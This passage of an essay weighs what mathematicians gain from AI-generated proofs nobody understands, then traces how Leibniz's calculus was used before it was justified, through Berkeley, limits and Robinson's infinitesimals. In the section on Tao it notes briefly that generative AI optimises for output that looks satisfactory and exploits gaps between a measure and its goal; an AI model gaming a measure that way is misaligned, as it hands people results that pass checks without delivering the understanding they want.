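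But mathematicians might not stop. Someone with a ten-step plan for proving a theorem might spend five years trying to prove step four before discovering that it is false. With the oracle, they could find out in a minute and try a weaker version the same afternoon. The oracle would be extremely useful to anyone who still wanted to know why theorems are true. Rav may be right that most people would lose interest, but that is a prediction about their motives and careers, and a thought experiment isn't much evidence for it.

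Weatherall and Wolfson also argue that formal proofs generally aren't what justifies mathematicians' beliefs. Logicians designed formal systems to capture arguments that mathematicians already accepted, so when a good proof can be formalised, this mostly shows that the logicians succeeded. That was a fair description of mathematics when the paper appeared in February 2026, but it doesn't fit the Riemann hypothesis, where the formal proof came without a readable one and is the reason people are now certain. Justifying belief is part of a proof's value, and correctness is evidently enough for that part, though mathematicians may care less about it than about other parts.

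### Theorems and the concepts behind them

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the former research mathematician David Bessis (2026) says he thinks that theorems were never the main achievement. His example is what he considers his second-best result, Theorem 0.5 in an old preprint on Garside categories, a specialised part of algebra. The theorem was easy to state and prove. The hard part was suspecting that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to express.

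Bessis never submitted the preprint to a journal, but other mathematicians adopted its language, which appears in a 700-page book. One of its definitions also helped him solve a well-known problem in a second paper, which made his reputation. He jokes that the David who solved the problem is a "social parasite" of the David who wrote the definitions. *The fall of the theorem economy* describes a system in which mathematicians created value by introducing concepts but could earn a living only from theorems. Collas (2026) similarly claims in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that the part of mathematics machines can now produce was always "the residue of the work rather than its product".

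If this is right, a theorem used to be good evidence that someone had created a valuable concept, but it is weaker evidence now that AI can produce theorems without creating such concepts.

However, anyone can write down a new definition, and it's hard to see how to tell good ones from bad ones without theorems. Mathematicians had reason to think Bessis's definitions were good because they made an interesting theorem easy and helped solve an old problem. A long machine proof also contains definitions, and Bessis's argument doesn't show that they are all worthless. Bessis admits that research isn't always like this example, and a mathematician who spent ten years on one difficult estimate would probably describe it differently.

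### Wanting to know whether

The simplest argument for valuing an unexplained result is that truth is worth having even without the reason for it. Mathematicians wondered for more than 160 years whether the Riemann hypothesis was true. If someone had offered them a reliable yes or no with no explanation, most would surely have taken it.

This can't be because every truth is valuable. There are infinitely many truths, like 37 × 43 = 1591, that nobody will ever want. People want answers to the questions they care about, and they often care about a question because they expect to learn something from the answer. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, says on its website that a proof gives "not only certitude, but also understanding". Still, people who have wondered about something for years usually also want the answer for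 its own sake. Giving them that answer seems like a real but modest benefit of an unexplained result.

András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, makes a more practical argument in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He thinks that mathematics should aim to increase public knowledge and understanding, whoever makes the discoveries, and that preserving rewarding work for researchers isn't a good enough reason to keep AI away from a problem. That would be like cancer researchers refusing to use AI to find a cure in a few weeks because they valued running experiments. If mathematicians' problems matter to the public, people who want to exclude AI need to say what the public gets in return, and if the problems don't matter, it isn't clear why anyone should pay mathematicians to work on them.

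A cure for cancer helps patients who don't know how it works, so the comparison doesn't fit most theorems. The public usually benefits from pure mathematics because someone understands a theorem well enough to build something else on it, possibly decades later. If nobody understands the theorem, the public may never get much of that benefit.

Juhász's argument is consistent with this. He writes that when an AI system produces a checkable, readable proof instead of a yes or no, other people can study and generalise its techniques. That is a strong reason to let AI work on open problems, but a much weaker reason to be content with results that nobody can explain.

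### What a bare truth is good for

Some theorems are useful as soon as people know they are true. Number theorists have spent decades proving results that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". In 1976, for example, Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the hypothesis is true, the usual estimate of the number of primes below *x* is wrong by less than √*x* × log *x* ÷ 8π whenever *x* is at least 2657. For primes below 10⁴⁰, the estimate is then accurate to better than one part in 10¹⁷. Fifty years later, in November 2026, mathematicians could remove the "if" without understanding anything about the proof.

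Knowing the answer also saves people time. Nobody needs to search for a zero off the line any more, and anyone whose argument implies there is one can be sure they have made a mistake. Someone looking for a better proof no longer has to worry that the statement might be false, or that the usual axioms might neither prove nor disprove it.

How much an unexplained result helps depends on how unsure people were beforehand. Most number theorists already believed the Riemann hypothesis and planned their work accordingly, so the news probably changed few of their plans. A surprising answer helps more. In May 2026 AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years, so anyone trying to prove it could stop immediately.

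Knowing only whether a theorem is true gives very little help in finding a proof. If you have five ideas for proving it, learning that it is true rules out none of them and doesn't tell you which to try first. A formal proof contains more information, but someone has to extract it.

### Proof first, understanding later

Perhaps AI only changes the order in which mathematicians arrive at proof and understanding. They used to need some understanding before they could find a proof, and now they can get the proof first. On this view, little is lost as long as people eventually understand.

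History gives this some support, since a good deal of understanding has always come after the first proof. Avigad mentions that Richard Dedekind published four versions of his proof of one theorem about factorisation. Avigad and Rebecca Morris also traced the proofs of a theorem about primes from Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet's first publication in 1837 to a version from 1927, and learned a lot from the changes about how mathematical abstraction works. Nobody thinks Dirichlet should have delayed publication until the proof had reached its 1927 form.

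But Dirichlet understood his own proof, and other mathematicians could ask him about it. Tao points out that authors help others absorb a result by describing their insights and false starts, while AI systems reveal little about how they found a proof, especially when a company keeps their workings secret. So mathematicians may have more work to do to understand an AI proof than they had with Dirichlet's, and fewer people to ask about it.

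A second worry is that searching for a solution teaches people things they can't learn from the solution itself. The mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin, whom Gamburd quotes, compares finding a solution and being given one to climbing Mount Everest and being airdropped on the summit. Gowers's attempt on Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much a search can teach, even when the problem has already been solved. Leonhard Euler had proved the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier, and Gowers learned just as much anyway. However, Gowers didn't know about Euler's proof, and he might have spent the afternoon doing something else if he had.

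So the answer can probably come before the explanation without much loss, if people keep searching for reasons once they know the answer. Whether they do depends on what they enjoy and what their colleagues reward, and may well differ between an eleven-year-old and a postdoc who needs a job.

### What would count as an advance

To tell whether people understand a result, we need some idea of what understanding is, and philosophers disagree about this too. A Boston Review essay lists some recent proposals. Understanding a proof might mean being able to reconstruct the plan behind it, having the abilities needed to reason successfully, or standing in a certain relation to a part of mathematics, which typically involves things like unification and visualisation. The essay suggests that what you think of AI mathematics may depend on which philosopher you prefer. But the choice doesn't matter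 much for a result that comes with no explanation, because someone who has only learned that the Riemann hypothesis is true can't reconstruct the plan of its proof and hasn't unified or visualised anything.

The second proposal, Avigad's, is the easiest to apply because you can measure an advance by what people could do after it that they couldn't do before. Number theorists credit Riemann's work on the zeta function with making it possible for Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin to prove the prime number theorem in 1896. That theorem gives the approximate number of primes below a large number. Riemann had, in part, written down a definition and derived some of its properties. This was a great advance because of the arguments others could then make.

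Mathematicians have been able to state Schoenfeld's bound unconditionally since November. Taken literally, this account implies that the Lean file has therefore already increased their understanding. That would be a strange conclusion, because Rav's oracle would have given them the same ability.

The obvious fix is to set aside whatever people could do just from being told that the theorem is true, and see what is left. For the Riemann hypothesis, a natural test starts with functions that Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described in 1936. These have much in common with the zeta function, and one of them has the same kind of symmetry about the line but also has zeros off it. Someone who understands why the Riemann hypothesis is true should be able to say which step of the proof fails for that function, and should have some idea of how far the proof extends to the many related functions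 whose zeros mathematicians do expect to lie on the line. Being told by an oracle that the hypothesis is true doesn't help with the first task, and neither does a certificate that the proof is correct.

The ability also has to belong to the person. A mathematician who can pass the test only by asking Claude and reading out the reply has gained a useful assistant but doesn't yet understand the proof.

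Another test, suggested by Gowers and reported by Gamburd, is whether AI systems can prove theorems by methods that are surprising at first but "with hindsight come to seem beautiful and natural". Many mathematicians probably hope for this. But a method can seem natural to someone who has merely got used to it, so it's safer to ask what that person can do with it.

### Tao's five stages

Tao breaks the solution of a problem into five stages. He derives them by starting with the simplest goal, which is to solve as many open problems as possible, and repeatedly asking how mathematicians could achieve it and still be disappointed.

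If AI systems only generate solutions, many will be wrong. Mathematicians often receive false proofs of the Riemann hypothesis by email. The second stage is therefore verification, but that could still leave correct proofs that nobody understands. A database of problems posed by Erdős already contained dozens of proofs submitted with the help of AI, and in many cases no expert had offered to vouch for them. Some of the people who submitted the proofs said they weren't qualified to vouch for them themselves.

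The third stage is therefore exposition, writing the proof so that other mathematicians can follow it. Tao says a proof can be too well written. When people write up a proof, they tend to reveal which parts they found hard, perhaps through an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, so readers know where to slow down. Tao learned a lot as a young mathematician from struggling through Jean Bourgain's difficult papers. AI systems tend to write smoothly about everything, and can spend a page on something trivial but pass quickly over the one new idea. Tao expects them to get better at exposition, and if they do, they may write some of the explanations themselves.

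The fourth stage is digestion, in which other mathematicians absorb a result and use it. Authors can encourage this but can't do it for them. In the last stage, which Tao calls canonicalisation, mathematicians find the right general form of the theorem and replace its first proof with the right one, and the result enters textbooks. AI systems also depend on this stage, because they learned mathematics from theories that people had already organised.

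For most of history, nobody needed to list these stages, because progress on the first usually brought progress on the rest. The number of solved problems was therefore a reasonable proxy for everything else mathematicians cared about. Tao's worry is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A school judged by its exam results can raise them by teaching better, but also by drilling pupils on past papers. The number of solved problems was a good measure only as long as there was no similar way to raise it without progress on the other stages.

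Tao gives two reasons to expect that AI will break the connection. First, generative AI optimises for output that looks satisfactory, so it is unusually good at finding gaps between a measure and what it is supposed to measure. Second, AI companies have a financial incentive to produce achievements that are easy to announce, and solving a famous problem is easier to announce than helping some people understand number theory.

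The first reason needs a qualification for formal proofs, because a proof checker rejects proofs that only look correct. A proof that passes is correct but may still not be understood. Gamburd's version of the argument fits this case better: a checker gives the same reward for a readable proof as for an unreadable one, so training a system on its verdicts does not favor readable proofs.

If AI speeds up the early stages and the late ones stay slow, unfinished work will pile up in between. Tao expects proofs to accumulate faster than people can verify them, and verified proofs faster than anyone can write them up. Even the published proofs would be too numerous for mathematicians to work into the standard theory. If so, each new unexplained result adds less to understanding than the one before, because it joins a longer queue for the same few experts. With more proofs to choose from, though,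 those experts can study only the ones that seem most likely to be worth the effort.

Tao proposes giving less credit for being first to prove a result and more for the work that follows. He suggests that nobody should publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it, and that mathematicians should treat a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even if a program has verified it. This makes sense as a rule about credit, because it rewards the slow work of explaining proofs. But it would be an odd description of what mathematicians know. If a program verified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody could explain, they would have to call the proof incomplete while being certain that the hypothesis is true.

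The remedy also conflicts with an old prejudice against exposition. Bessis quotes the number theorist G. H. Hardy, who wrote that exposition is "work for second-rate minds". Hardy could think so without much risk, because in his day someone usually understood a theorem by the time it was proved.

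## Historical case: Leibniz's calculus before it was justified

Calculus is a famous case of mathematicians getting right answers long before they could agree on how to justify them. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz published its basic rules in 1684, and within a few years other people were using them to solve problems that no one had solved before. Nearly all mathematicians eventually accepted a justification, but not until the nineteenth century, and historians still disagree about whether Leibniz had a justification of his own.

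Isaac Newton had developed an equivalent method in 1665 and 1666, but his main accounts of it came out many years after he wrote them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Continuity and Infinitesimals*. Leibniz was slow to publish too. The Mathematical Association of America dates his discovery of one of the main rules to autumn 1676.

### Rules almost without proofs

Leibniz's *A new method for finding maxima and minima* (1684), a seven-page article in a Leipzig journal, explained how to find tangents. A tangent is the straight line that touches a curve at a point and has the same slope there. Tangents are useful partly for finding the highest and lowest points of a smooth curve, where the tangent is level.

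Leibniz starts by choosing any finite length and calling it *dx*. If you follow the tangent until you have moved *dx* sideways, the distance you have risen is *dy*, which is also finite. He then lists rules for calculating with these quantities: *d*(*x* + *v*) = *dx* + *dv* for sums, *d*(*xv*) = *x dv* + *v dx* for products, and *d*(*xᵃ*) = *axᵃ*⁻¹ *dx* for powers. He doesn't prove any of them, and only remarks that the demonstration will be easy once the reader considers that *dx* and *dy* can stand for momentary changes in *x* and *y*. Later he adds that finding a tangent means drawing a line through two points of the curve an infinitely small distance apart.

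The paper also contained mistakes. Its translator, Ian Bruce, notes that Leibniz mixed up convex and concave and used the wrong lengths to define *dy*, an error he didn't correct until 1695.

The examples were more persuasive. If light travelling from a point in air to a point in water takes the path with the least total resistance, Leibniz's rules quickly give the law of refraction, which fixes the ratio between the sines of the two angles that the ray makes with the perpendicular to the surface. He boasted that others had reached this law in a roundabout way and that a skilled person could now do it in three lines. He also solved a problem that René Descartes had not, which was to find a curve whose tangent always meets the axis at the same horizontal distance from the point where it touches the curve. Leibniz's rules turn this into the condition that the curve's height is proportional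 to its rate of increase. The height therefore multiplies by the same factor whenever *x* goes up by equal steps, so the curve is what we now call an exponential.

A reader could therefore confirm that the rules gave right answers without seeing why. In Basel, the brothers Jacob and Johann Bernoulli came across the paper around 1687 (Peiffer 2006, *Jacob Bernoulli, teacher and rival of his brother Johann*). They spent the next three years trying to understand it by applying it to known problems in mechanics, according to the British Society for the History of Mathematics' *Scientific Challenges and Encryption of Discoveries in the 17th Century Rational Mechanics*. MacTutor's *Bernoulli Johann* credits them with being the first to fully understand Leibniz's abbreviated presentation. Johann then taught the calculus to the French marquis Guillaume de l'Hôpital, who turned the lessons into the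 first textbook on the subject in 1696.

The Bernoullis, two very able mathematicians, took about three years to learn the calculus, and a textbook took twelve years to appear. If understanding is a matter of what people can do, as Avigad proposes, the Bernoullis understood the calculus very well, since they could adapt it to problems Leibniz hadn't mentioned. But they couldn't give it a rigorous foundation.

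### One slope, and Berkeley's objection

Take the curve *y* = *x*² and find its slope at *x* = 3, where *y* = 9. If *x* increases by an infinitely small amount *dx*, the new height is (3 + *dx*)², which is 9 + 6*dx* + *dx*². The height has therefore increased by

*dy* = 6*dx* + *dx*².

Dividing by *dx* gives *dy*/*dx* = 6 + *dx*. Since *dx* is infinitely small, you drop it, and the slope is 6.

You can check this without calculus. The line with slope 6 through the point is *y* = 6*x* − 9. The curve is above this line by *x*² − 6*x* + 9, which is (*x* − 3)². This difference is zero at *x* = 3 and positive everywhere else, so the line touches the curve only at that point and otherwise stays below it.

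The philosopher George Berkeley, in *The Analyst* (1734), argued that such calculations prove nothing. He addressed the book to an "infidel mathematician", and wanted to show that people who mocked the mysteries of religion accepted worse ones in their own work. Applied to this example, his argument is:

1. When you divide by *dx*, it can't be zero.
2. When you replace 6 + *dx* with 6, *dx* has to be zero, because otherwise these are different numbers.
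3. A proof can't assume something, later assume the opposite, and keep what it got from the first assumption.

Therefore the calculation doesn't prove that the slope is 6.

Berkeley pointed out that the trick works only if you divide by *dx* before setting it to zero. In the other order, you just get 0 = 0. He aimed this objection at Newton, who let his small increments vanish at the end of the calculation. Berkeley called these increments "the Ghosts of departed Quantities". Leibniz's followers could reply that *dx* was never zero, only too small to matter. But then the answer is slightly wrong, and Berkeley quoted Newton's own principle that mathematicians shouldn't neglect even the smallest errors.

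Berkeley didn't deny that the slope was 6. "I have no Controversy about your Conclusions," he wrote, "but only about your Logic and Method." He expected mathematicians to defend the method by its results, and answered that this meant giving up demonstration for induction. He was right, but a method that has given the correct answer whenever anyone could check it still deserves some trust, much as a calculator does. This justification is weaker than a proof, and it weakens further when people apply the method to problems unlike those they have checked.

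Leibniz had faced critics decades earlier. One of them, the Dutch philosopher Bernard Nieuwentijt, took the square of an infinitesimal to be zero (Katz and Kuhlemann, 2025, *Leibniz's contested infinitesimals*). Then (3 + *dx*)² is exactly 9 + 6*dx*, and the slope is 6 without dropping any terms. But Leibniz also used changes in *dy* to tell which way a curve bends. For *y* = *x*² the change in *dy* is 2*dx*², which Nieuwentijt would count as zero, so this test couldn't tell the parabola from a straight line. Leibniz replied in 1695 that he counted two quantities as equal if their difference was incomparably smaller than they were. This describes his practice but doesn't explain why the difference can safely be ignored.

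Around 1700, Michel Rolle started a lively debate about the calculus at the French Academy (Kanovei, Katz and colleagues, 2026, *A philosophical history of infinitesimals*). Rolle argued that the calculus gave wrong answers. Pierre Varignon defended it by showing that Rolle had misapplied the rules.

### Errors that cancel

Berkeley knew he had to explain how such bad reasoning kept leading to the truth. He argued that mathematicians made two errors that cancelled each other out.

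One of his examples uses the same curve, *y* = *x*². The tangent at *x* = 3 crosses the horizontal axis at 1.5, so the distance along the axis from there to 3 is also 1.5. This distance can be calculated by drawing a line through the points on the curve at *x* = 3 and *x* = 3 + *v*. The line crosses the axis at a distance of 9/(6 + *v*) from 3. Treating the line as the tangent and dropping *v* gives 9/6, or 1.5.

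Suppose *v* is 1, which is far from infinitely small. The first error comes from using the line through the two points, which gives 9/7, about 0.21 less than the correct distance. Dropping *v* is the second error, and it changes 9/7 to 9/6, which adds the same 0.21 back. Berkeley noted that the two errors cancel even if *v* is a yard long. He said that mathematicians who reason this way arrive "though not at Science, yet at Truth".

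Berkeley's argument is clever, and his arithmetic is right, but it doesn't explain much. You can only tell the errors are equal if you already know that the correct distance is 1.5. In another example, he gets the correct tangent from a theorem that Apollonius had proved about parabolas in ancient Greece. He couldn't have said whether the errors would cancel for a curve whose tangent nobody knew. Any mistaken calculation that ends in the right answer contains errors that cancel, so we still need to know why dropping *v* makes up for the first error every time.

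Berkeley compared people who used the calculus to sailors who navigate by astronomical rules they don't understand. The comparison seems fair for someone who had only memorised the rules for powers and products, but less fair for the people who were inventing new uses for them.

### What the method produced in the meantime

Most of those people carried on anyway. The philosopher Auguste Comte, whom Peiffer quotes, wrote that for a long time the Bernoullis answered sceptics only by solving problems nobody had dared hope to solve.

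In May 1690 Jacob Bernoulli challenged mathematicians to find the shape of a chain hanging from its two ends. The shape looks like a parabola but isn't one. Balancing the forces on the chain shows that its slope at any point is proportional to the length of chain between there and the lowest point. The calculus can turn this statement about *dy*/*dx* into a description of the whole curve, now called the catenary. It is the average of an exponential curve, which had appeared in Leibniz's 1684 paper, and its mirror image. Leibniz solved the problem in 1690, according to the encyclopedia article *Bernoulli, Jakob (Jacques) I*, and published his solution the next year, alongside those of Johann Bernoulli and Christiaan Huygens. Huygens used older geometrical methods, so the calculus wasn't the only way to solve the problem.

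Johann's own challenge, the brachistochrone problem, became even more famous. The task was to find the shape of the slide that takes a ball in the shortest time from one point to a lower one not directly below it. A straight line is the shortest route, but a steeper start is faster because the ball gains speed early. The answer is a cycloid, the path of a point on the rim of a rolling wheel. Johann found it by imagining light passing through many thin layers, travelling a little faster in each than in the one above. In each layer, he applied the law of refraction that Leibniz had used to demonstrate his rules. *Mathematics and diplomacy* (van Maanen, 2016) describes the brothers' long quarrel over this problem and Leibniz's attempts to reconcile them. Jacob's solution was less elegant, but it was easier to generalise and helped start the calculus of variations, the study of which curve or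 surface is best for some purpose.

Leonhard Euler, who had studied under Johann, then did much the same for mechanics. Newton's *Principia* had presented its arguments mostly as geometry, and a reader who had followed one of them might not know how to begin the next problem. In his *Mechanica* of 1736, Euler rewrote the theory of a moving point in Leibniz's notation, which turned many problems into equations that people could attack in similar ways. In the 1750s he found equations for the flow of a fluid without friction, and adding friction to them gives the Navier–Stokes equations. Yet Euler held that *dx* was simply zero and that 0/0 could have different values in different calculations, which would not have answered Berkeley's objections.

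So the method was productive even though its best users couldn't justify it, and it also gave them some explanations. For example, the fundamental theorem of the calculus says that the area under a graph of a curve's slope equals the curve's total rise. Blåsjö (2015), in *The myth of Leibniz's proof of the fundamental theorem of calculus*, thinks Leibniz would have argued for it roughly as follows. If we cut the area into thin strips of width *dx*, each strip has height *dy*/*dx*, so its area is *dy*, which is how much the curve rises over that strip. Adding up the areas of the strips therefore gives the total rise.

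You can see the same thing with whole numbers. The successive differences between 1, 4, 9 and 16 are 3, 5 and 7, which add up to 15, the difference between 16 and 1. Blåsjö suspects that Leibniz wouldn't have called his argument a proof, since it mostly spells out what the symbols mean. The argument wouldn't have satisfied Berkeley, but someone who follows it has a good idea of why the theorem is true. People who used the calculus therefore had much of the explanation before they had a solid justification, which is roughly the opposite of the situation with the Riemann proof.

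### What the missing foundations cost

The lack of foundations did little harm while mathematicians worked with familiar curves. It became a bigger problem when they started to add up infinitely many functions.

In 1821 Augustin-Louis Cauchy published a textbook meant to make calculus rigorous. One of its theorems is that if an infinite series of continuous functions converges for every *x*, its sum is also continuous. The proof seems reasonable. Cauchy split the series into its first *n* terms and the remainder. A small change in *x* makes only a small change to the first *n* terms, and the remainder is tiny if *n* is large, so the whole sum changes only a little.

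But the theorem is false as most readers would understand it. One counterexample is the series *x* + (*x*² − *x*) + (*x*³ − *x*²) + … for *x* from 0 to 1. Each term is continuous, and the running totals are *x*, *x*², *x*³ and so on. These approach 0 if *x* is below 1, but are always 1 if *x* is 1. So the sum is 0 for every *x* below 1 and jumps to 1 at *x* = 1.

The mistake is to assume that one value of *n* makes the remainder tiny for every *x*. Bringing the running total below 0.01 takes 44 terms when *x* is 0.9, 459 when it is 0.99, and 4603 when it is 0.999. No number of terms is enough for every *x* below 1. Niels Henrik Abel published a counterexample in 1826, and Philipp Seidel and George Stokes identified the missing condition two decades later. The condition, now called uniform convergence, requires a single number of terms to be enough for every *x* at once. The theorem is true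 if you add this condition.

Some historians, following the logician Abraham Robinson, think that Cauchy meant something different and was right. Cauchy still wrote about infinitely small quantities, so he may have required the series to converge even at points infinitely close to 1. At *x* = 1 − 1/*N*, where *N* is infinitely large, the running total after *N* terms is about 0.37, which isn't close to 0, so the series fails Cauchy's condition and isn't a counterexample. This reading may be correct, but Abel was about as good a reader as Cauchy could have hoped for, and he thought the theorem had exceptions. Without agreed foundations, excellent mathematicians couldn't tell what a theorem claimed or predict when it would fail.

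### The same slope with limits

The usual remedy is to replace infinitely small quantities with limits. Newton had come close to this idea, and in the eighteenth century Jean d'Alembert dismissed anything between something and nothing as a "chimera". Cauchy based his textbook on limits, though he explained them in terms of variables that approach a value. Karl Weierstrass and his students later removed the references to movement and the infinitely small.

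To find the slope of *y* = *x*² at 3, let *h* be any ordinary number other than zero. The slope of the line through the points at 3 and 3 + *h* is ((3 + *h*)² − 9)/*h*, which equals 6 + *h*. The slope of the curve is 6 because you can make 6 + *h* as close to 6 as you like by keeping *h* close enough to zero. More precisely, for every positive number *ε* there is a positive number *δ* such that 6 + *h* is within *ε* of 6 whenever *h* is between −*δ* and *δ* and isn't zero. Choosing *δ* = *ε* works. For example, 6 + *h* is within a thousandth of 6 whenever *h* is within a thousandth of zero.

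The limit definition answers Berkeley's objection. The division is legitimate because *h* is never zero, and the slopes 6 + *h* approach 6 without anyone claiming that they equal it. The definition also explains why the two errors he identified always cancel when a curve has a tangent. The tangent is defined as the line that the lines through two points on the curve approach, and dropping *v* was a quick way to find it.

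The definition also shows where the old method can fail. The graph of |*x*|, the size of *x* without its sign, has a sharp corner at 0. The slope of the line from there to a nearby point is 1 if the point is on the right and −1 if it is on the left, so there is no limit and no tangent. Someone who used only a positive *dx* would get a slope of 1, with nothing to show that this was wrong. In 1872 Weierstrass presented a continuous curve that has no tangent at any point, which many mathematicians had thought was impossible. Such a curve is hard to imagine if you think of a curve as a polygon with infinitely short sides.

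Limits gave calculus a better justification and made it clearer when the rules apply, but they made some of the explanations harder to see. Proving the fundamental theorem with limits requires estimating the error in each strip and showing that the sum of the errors becomes negligible. The proof still contains the idea that the little rises add up to the total rise, but a student can easily miss it among the inequalities.

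### The same slope with infinitesimals

Mathematicians had shown that they could do without infinitesimals, but not that infinitesimals were impossible. In the early twentieth century Felix Klein, whom Kanovei and colleagues quote, wondered whether someone could make them rigorous. He thought the first test would be using infinitesimals to prove the mean value theorem, which says that somewhere on any smooth stretch of curve the tangent is parallel to the line joining its ends. He complained that no one who had tried had "achieved anything positive".

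Robinson succeeded in the 1960s by showing that you can extend the ordinary numbers to a larger system, the hyperreals, that contains infinitesimals. *Historical infinitesimalists and modern historiography of infinitesimals* (2022) notes that he built on work by Thoralf Skolem, Edwin Hewitt and Jerzy Łoś.

One way to build this system is to treat sequences as numbers. The sequence 3, 3, 3, … represents the ordinary number 3, and you add and multiply sequences one place at a time. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … represents an infinitesimal. None of its entries is zero, but they eventually fall below every positive ordinary number. For example, they are less than a thousandth from the 1001st place onwards. Two sequences represent the same number if they agree in "almost all" places. The sets of places that count as almost all form a collection called an ultrafilter.

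In this system, let *dx* be any nonzero infinitesimal. The slope calculation gives 6 + *dx*, just as it did for Leibniz. Every hyperreal that isn't infinitely large is infinitely close to exactly one ordinary number, called its standard part. The standard part of 6 + *dx* is 6, and Robinson defines the slope as this standard part, provided every choice of *dx* gives the same one. This resolves the apparent contradiction, because 6 + *dx* is in effect rounded to 6 without ever being treated as equal to it. At the corner of |*x*|, positive and negative infinitesimals give different standard parts, so there is no slope.

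The transfer principle also explains why ordinary algebra works on *dx*. Under this principle, any statement in a certain formal language that is true of the ordinary numbers is also true of the hyperreals. The mean value theorem transfers, so the hyperreals pass Klein's test. But the language can't express every fact about the ordinary numbers. For example, any nonempty set of ordinary numbers with an upper bound has a least upper bound. The set of infinitesimals has no least upper bound, even though 1 is an upper bound. If *b* were the least upper bound, it would have to be positive. If *b* were infinitesimal, 2*b* would be a larger infinitesimal, and if it weren't, *b*/2 would be a smaller upper bound.

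By the time Robinson did this, nobody doubted that the slope of the curve was 6. He explained why Leibniz's followers had been so successful: they had been following rules that hold in a consistent number system, and rounding at the end. His methods also led to new results. In 1966 he and Allen Bernstein used infinitesimals to solve an open problem about operators, a kind of function on infinite-dimensional spaces. Paul Halmos then rewrote their proof without infinitesimals, which showed that they had helped in finding the proof but weren't essential to it.

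Some mathematicians disliked the ultrafilter that the construction needs, because nobody can write it down and proving that it exists takes a form of the axiom of choice. Kanovei and colleagues describe a newer theory of infinitesimals that avoids both. Any statement about ordinary mathematics that can be proved in this theory can also be proved in standard set theory without choice, so the theory carries no extra risk of contradiction.

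### Did Leibniz have a justification all along?

Robinson thought he had vindicated Leibniz. Historians still disagree about this, partly because they disagree about what Leibniz meant by an infinitesimal.

The philosopher Hidé Ishiguro argued that Leibniz's infinitesimals were only a manner of speaking. Richard Arthur, quoted in *Leibniz's well-founded fictions and their interpretations* (2018), agrees that the terms "really stand for variable finite quantities that can be taken as small as desired". On this reading, dropping *dx* from 6 + *dx* is shorthand for saying that a small enough finite *dx* brings the slope as close to 6 as you like. This is very nearly Weierstrass's definition of a limit. If the reading is right, Leibniz could have answered Berkeley's objection decades before Berkeley raised it.

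The best evidence for this reading is *De Quadratura Arithmetica*, a treatise on areas that Leibniz finished around 1676 but never published. In Proposition 6 he compares the area under a curve with the area of a finite number of rectangles, and shows that the difference can be made smaller than any given amount. This argument doesn't need infinitely small quantities. He also told Johann Bernoulli in 1698 that he could prove by contradiction whatever he concluded using infinitesimals.

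Mikhail Katz and colleagues have argued for years that Leibniz's infinitesimals were fictions of another kind, more like the square root of −1. Mathematicians can calculate with one, and treat it as distinct from every ordinary number, without believing that it exists in nature. Kanovei and colleagues quote Leibniz's remark that infinitesimals are "something existing and not an absolute nothing". They also point to Proposition 11 of the same treatise, where Leibniz considers a curve that gets ever closer to a line without reaching it. He describes a point on the curve that is infinitely close to the line and infinitely far along it.

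Their other main evidence is Leibniz's law of continuity, according to which the rules for finite quantities also work for infinite ones. For instance, if you move one focus of an ellipse infinitely far away, you can treat the resulting parabola as an ellipse. *Leibniz's Infinitesimals* (2012) makes the following argument:

1. If infinitesimals were only shorthand for finite quantities, the law would just mean that the rules for finite quantities work for finite quantities.
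2. Leibniz wouldn't have made so much of such a trivial law.

Therefore they weren't just shorthand.

This argument has some force, but its first step isn't quite right. Even if *dx* is shorthand, it isn't obvious that treating it like a number never leads to errors. Leibniz might have intended the law as a guarantee that it doesn't, which would be far from trivial.

*Leibniz vs Ishiguro* (2016), which rejects Ishiguro's reading, interprets a letter of February 1702 as describing two separate methods, one that uses fictions and one that uses only finite quantities, with the second available to anyone who found the first lacking. Both sides can therefore agree that Leibniz believed in a finite alternative, but they disagree about whether *dx* was an abbreviation for it.

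Scholars also disagree about whether Leibniz thought infinitesimals were contradictory. In *On the Unviability of Interpreting Leibniz's Infinitesimals through Non-standard analysis*, Arthur and Rabouin argue from his conceptions of quantity, number and magnitude that Robinson's theory is the wrong framework for his ideas. According to Katz and Kuhlemann, Arthur and Rabouin think he regarded infinitesimals as contradictory. Leibniz did reject infinite wholes, such as the collection of all whole numbers, because a part could be as large as the whole. But Kanovei and colleagues reply that an infinitely long line with two ends isn't a whole of that kind, and that he accepted such lines in his mathematics.

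A third view is that Leibniz didn't much mind how the calculus was justified. Blåsjö's *Comment on Rabouin & Arthur (2020)*, from Intellectual Mathematics, lists several justifications available in the seventeenth century, including Greek-style proofs, approximations with an error as small as you like, and new kinds of number. Leibniz hinted at most of them and left metaphysicians to choose. Blåsjö thinks the unpublished treatise mostly repeats what leading mathematicians already knew about foundations, and that when Leibniz mentioned it later, he was nearly always interested in its particular results. In the 1698 letter to Johann, for example, he relies on his published work to justify infinitesimals, even though he has just mentioned the treatise.

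This third view fits Leibniz's public behaviour best, though it is hard to know what he believed privately. It seems clear that the law of continuity, whatever he meant by it, wasn't a complete justification. Some rules fail for infinitesimals, such as the least upper bound property, and Leibniz had no general way of telling which. Robinson's transfer principle resembles his law but specifies which statements carry over.

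For the question of how people come to understand things, what Leibniz's readers had matters more than what he believed. A full edition of the treatise didn't appear until 1993. The Bernoullis had seven pages of rules, a hint about infinitely small distances and some impressive examples, and from these they learned to use the calculus better than almost anyone. But they were learning from Leibniz, who had spent years on the subject, had a clear picture of what a tangent was, and at least sometimes knew how to prove his results by other means. If Ishiguro is right, Leibniz also knew why his rules worked but hadn't told them.

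## Historical cases: other methods that ran ahead, and the comparison with AI

Leibniz's calculus is one of several kinds of mathematics that people used before they could justify them. Five other cases differ in what was missing, what people did without it, how long they waited for it and what eventually supplied it. In one of these cases, many of the results turned out to be wrong.

### Bombelli and the square roots of negative numbers

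In 1545 Girolamo Cardano published a formula for solving cubic equations. For an equation of the form *x*³ = *px* + *q*, it is

*x* = ∛(*q*/2 + √(*q*²/4 − *p*³/27)) + ∛(*q*/2 − √(*q*²/4 − *p*³/27)).

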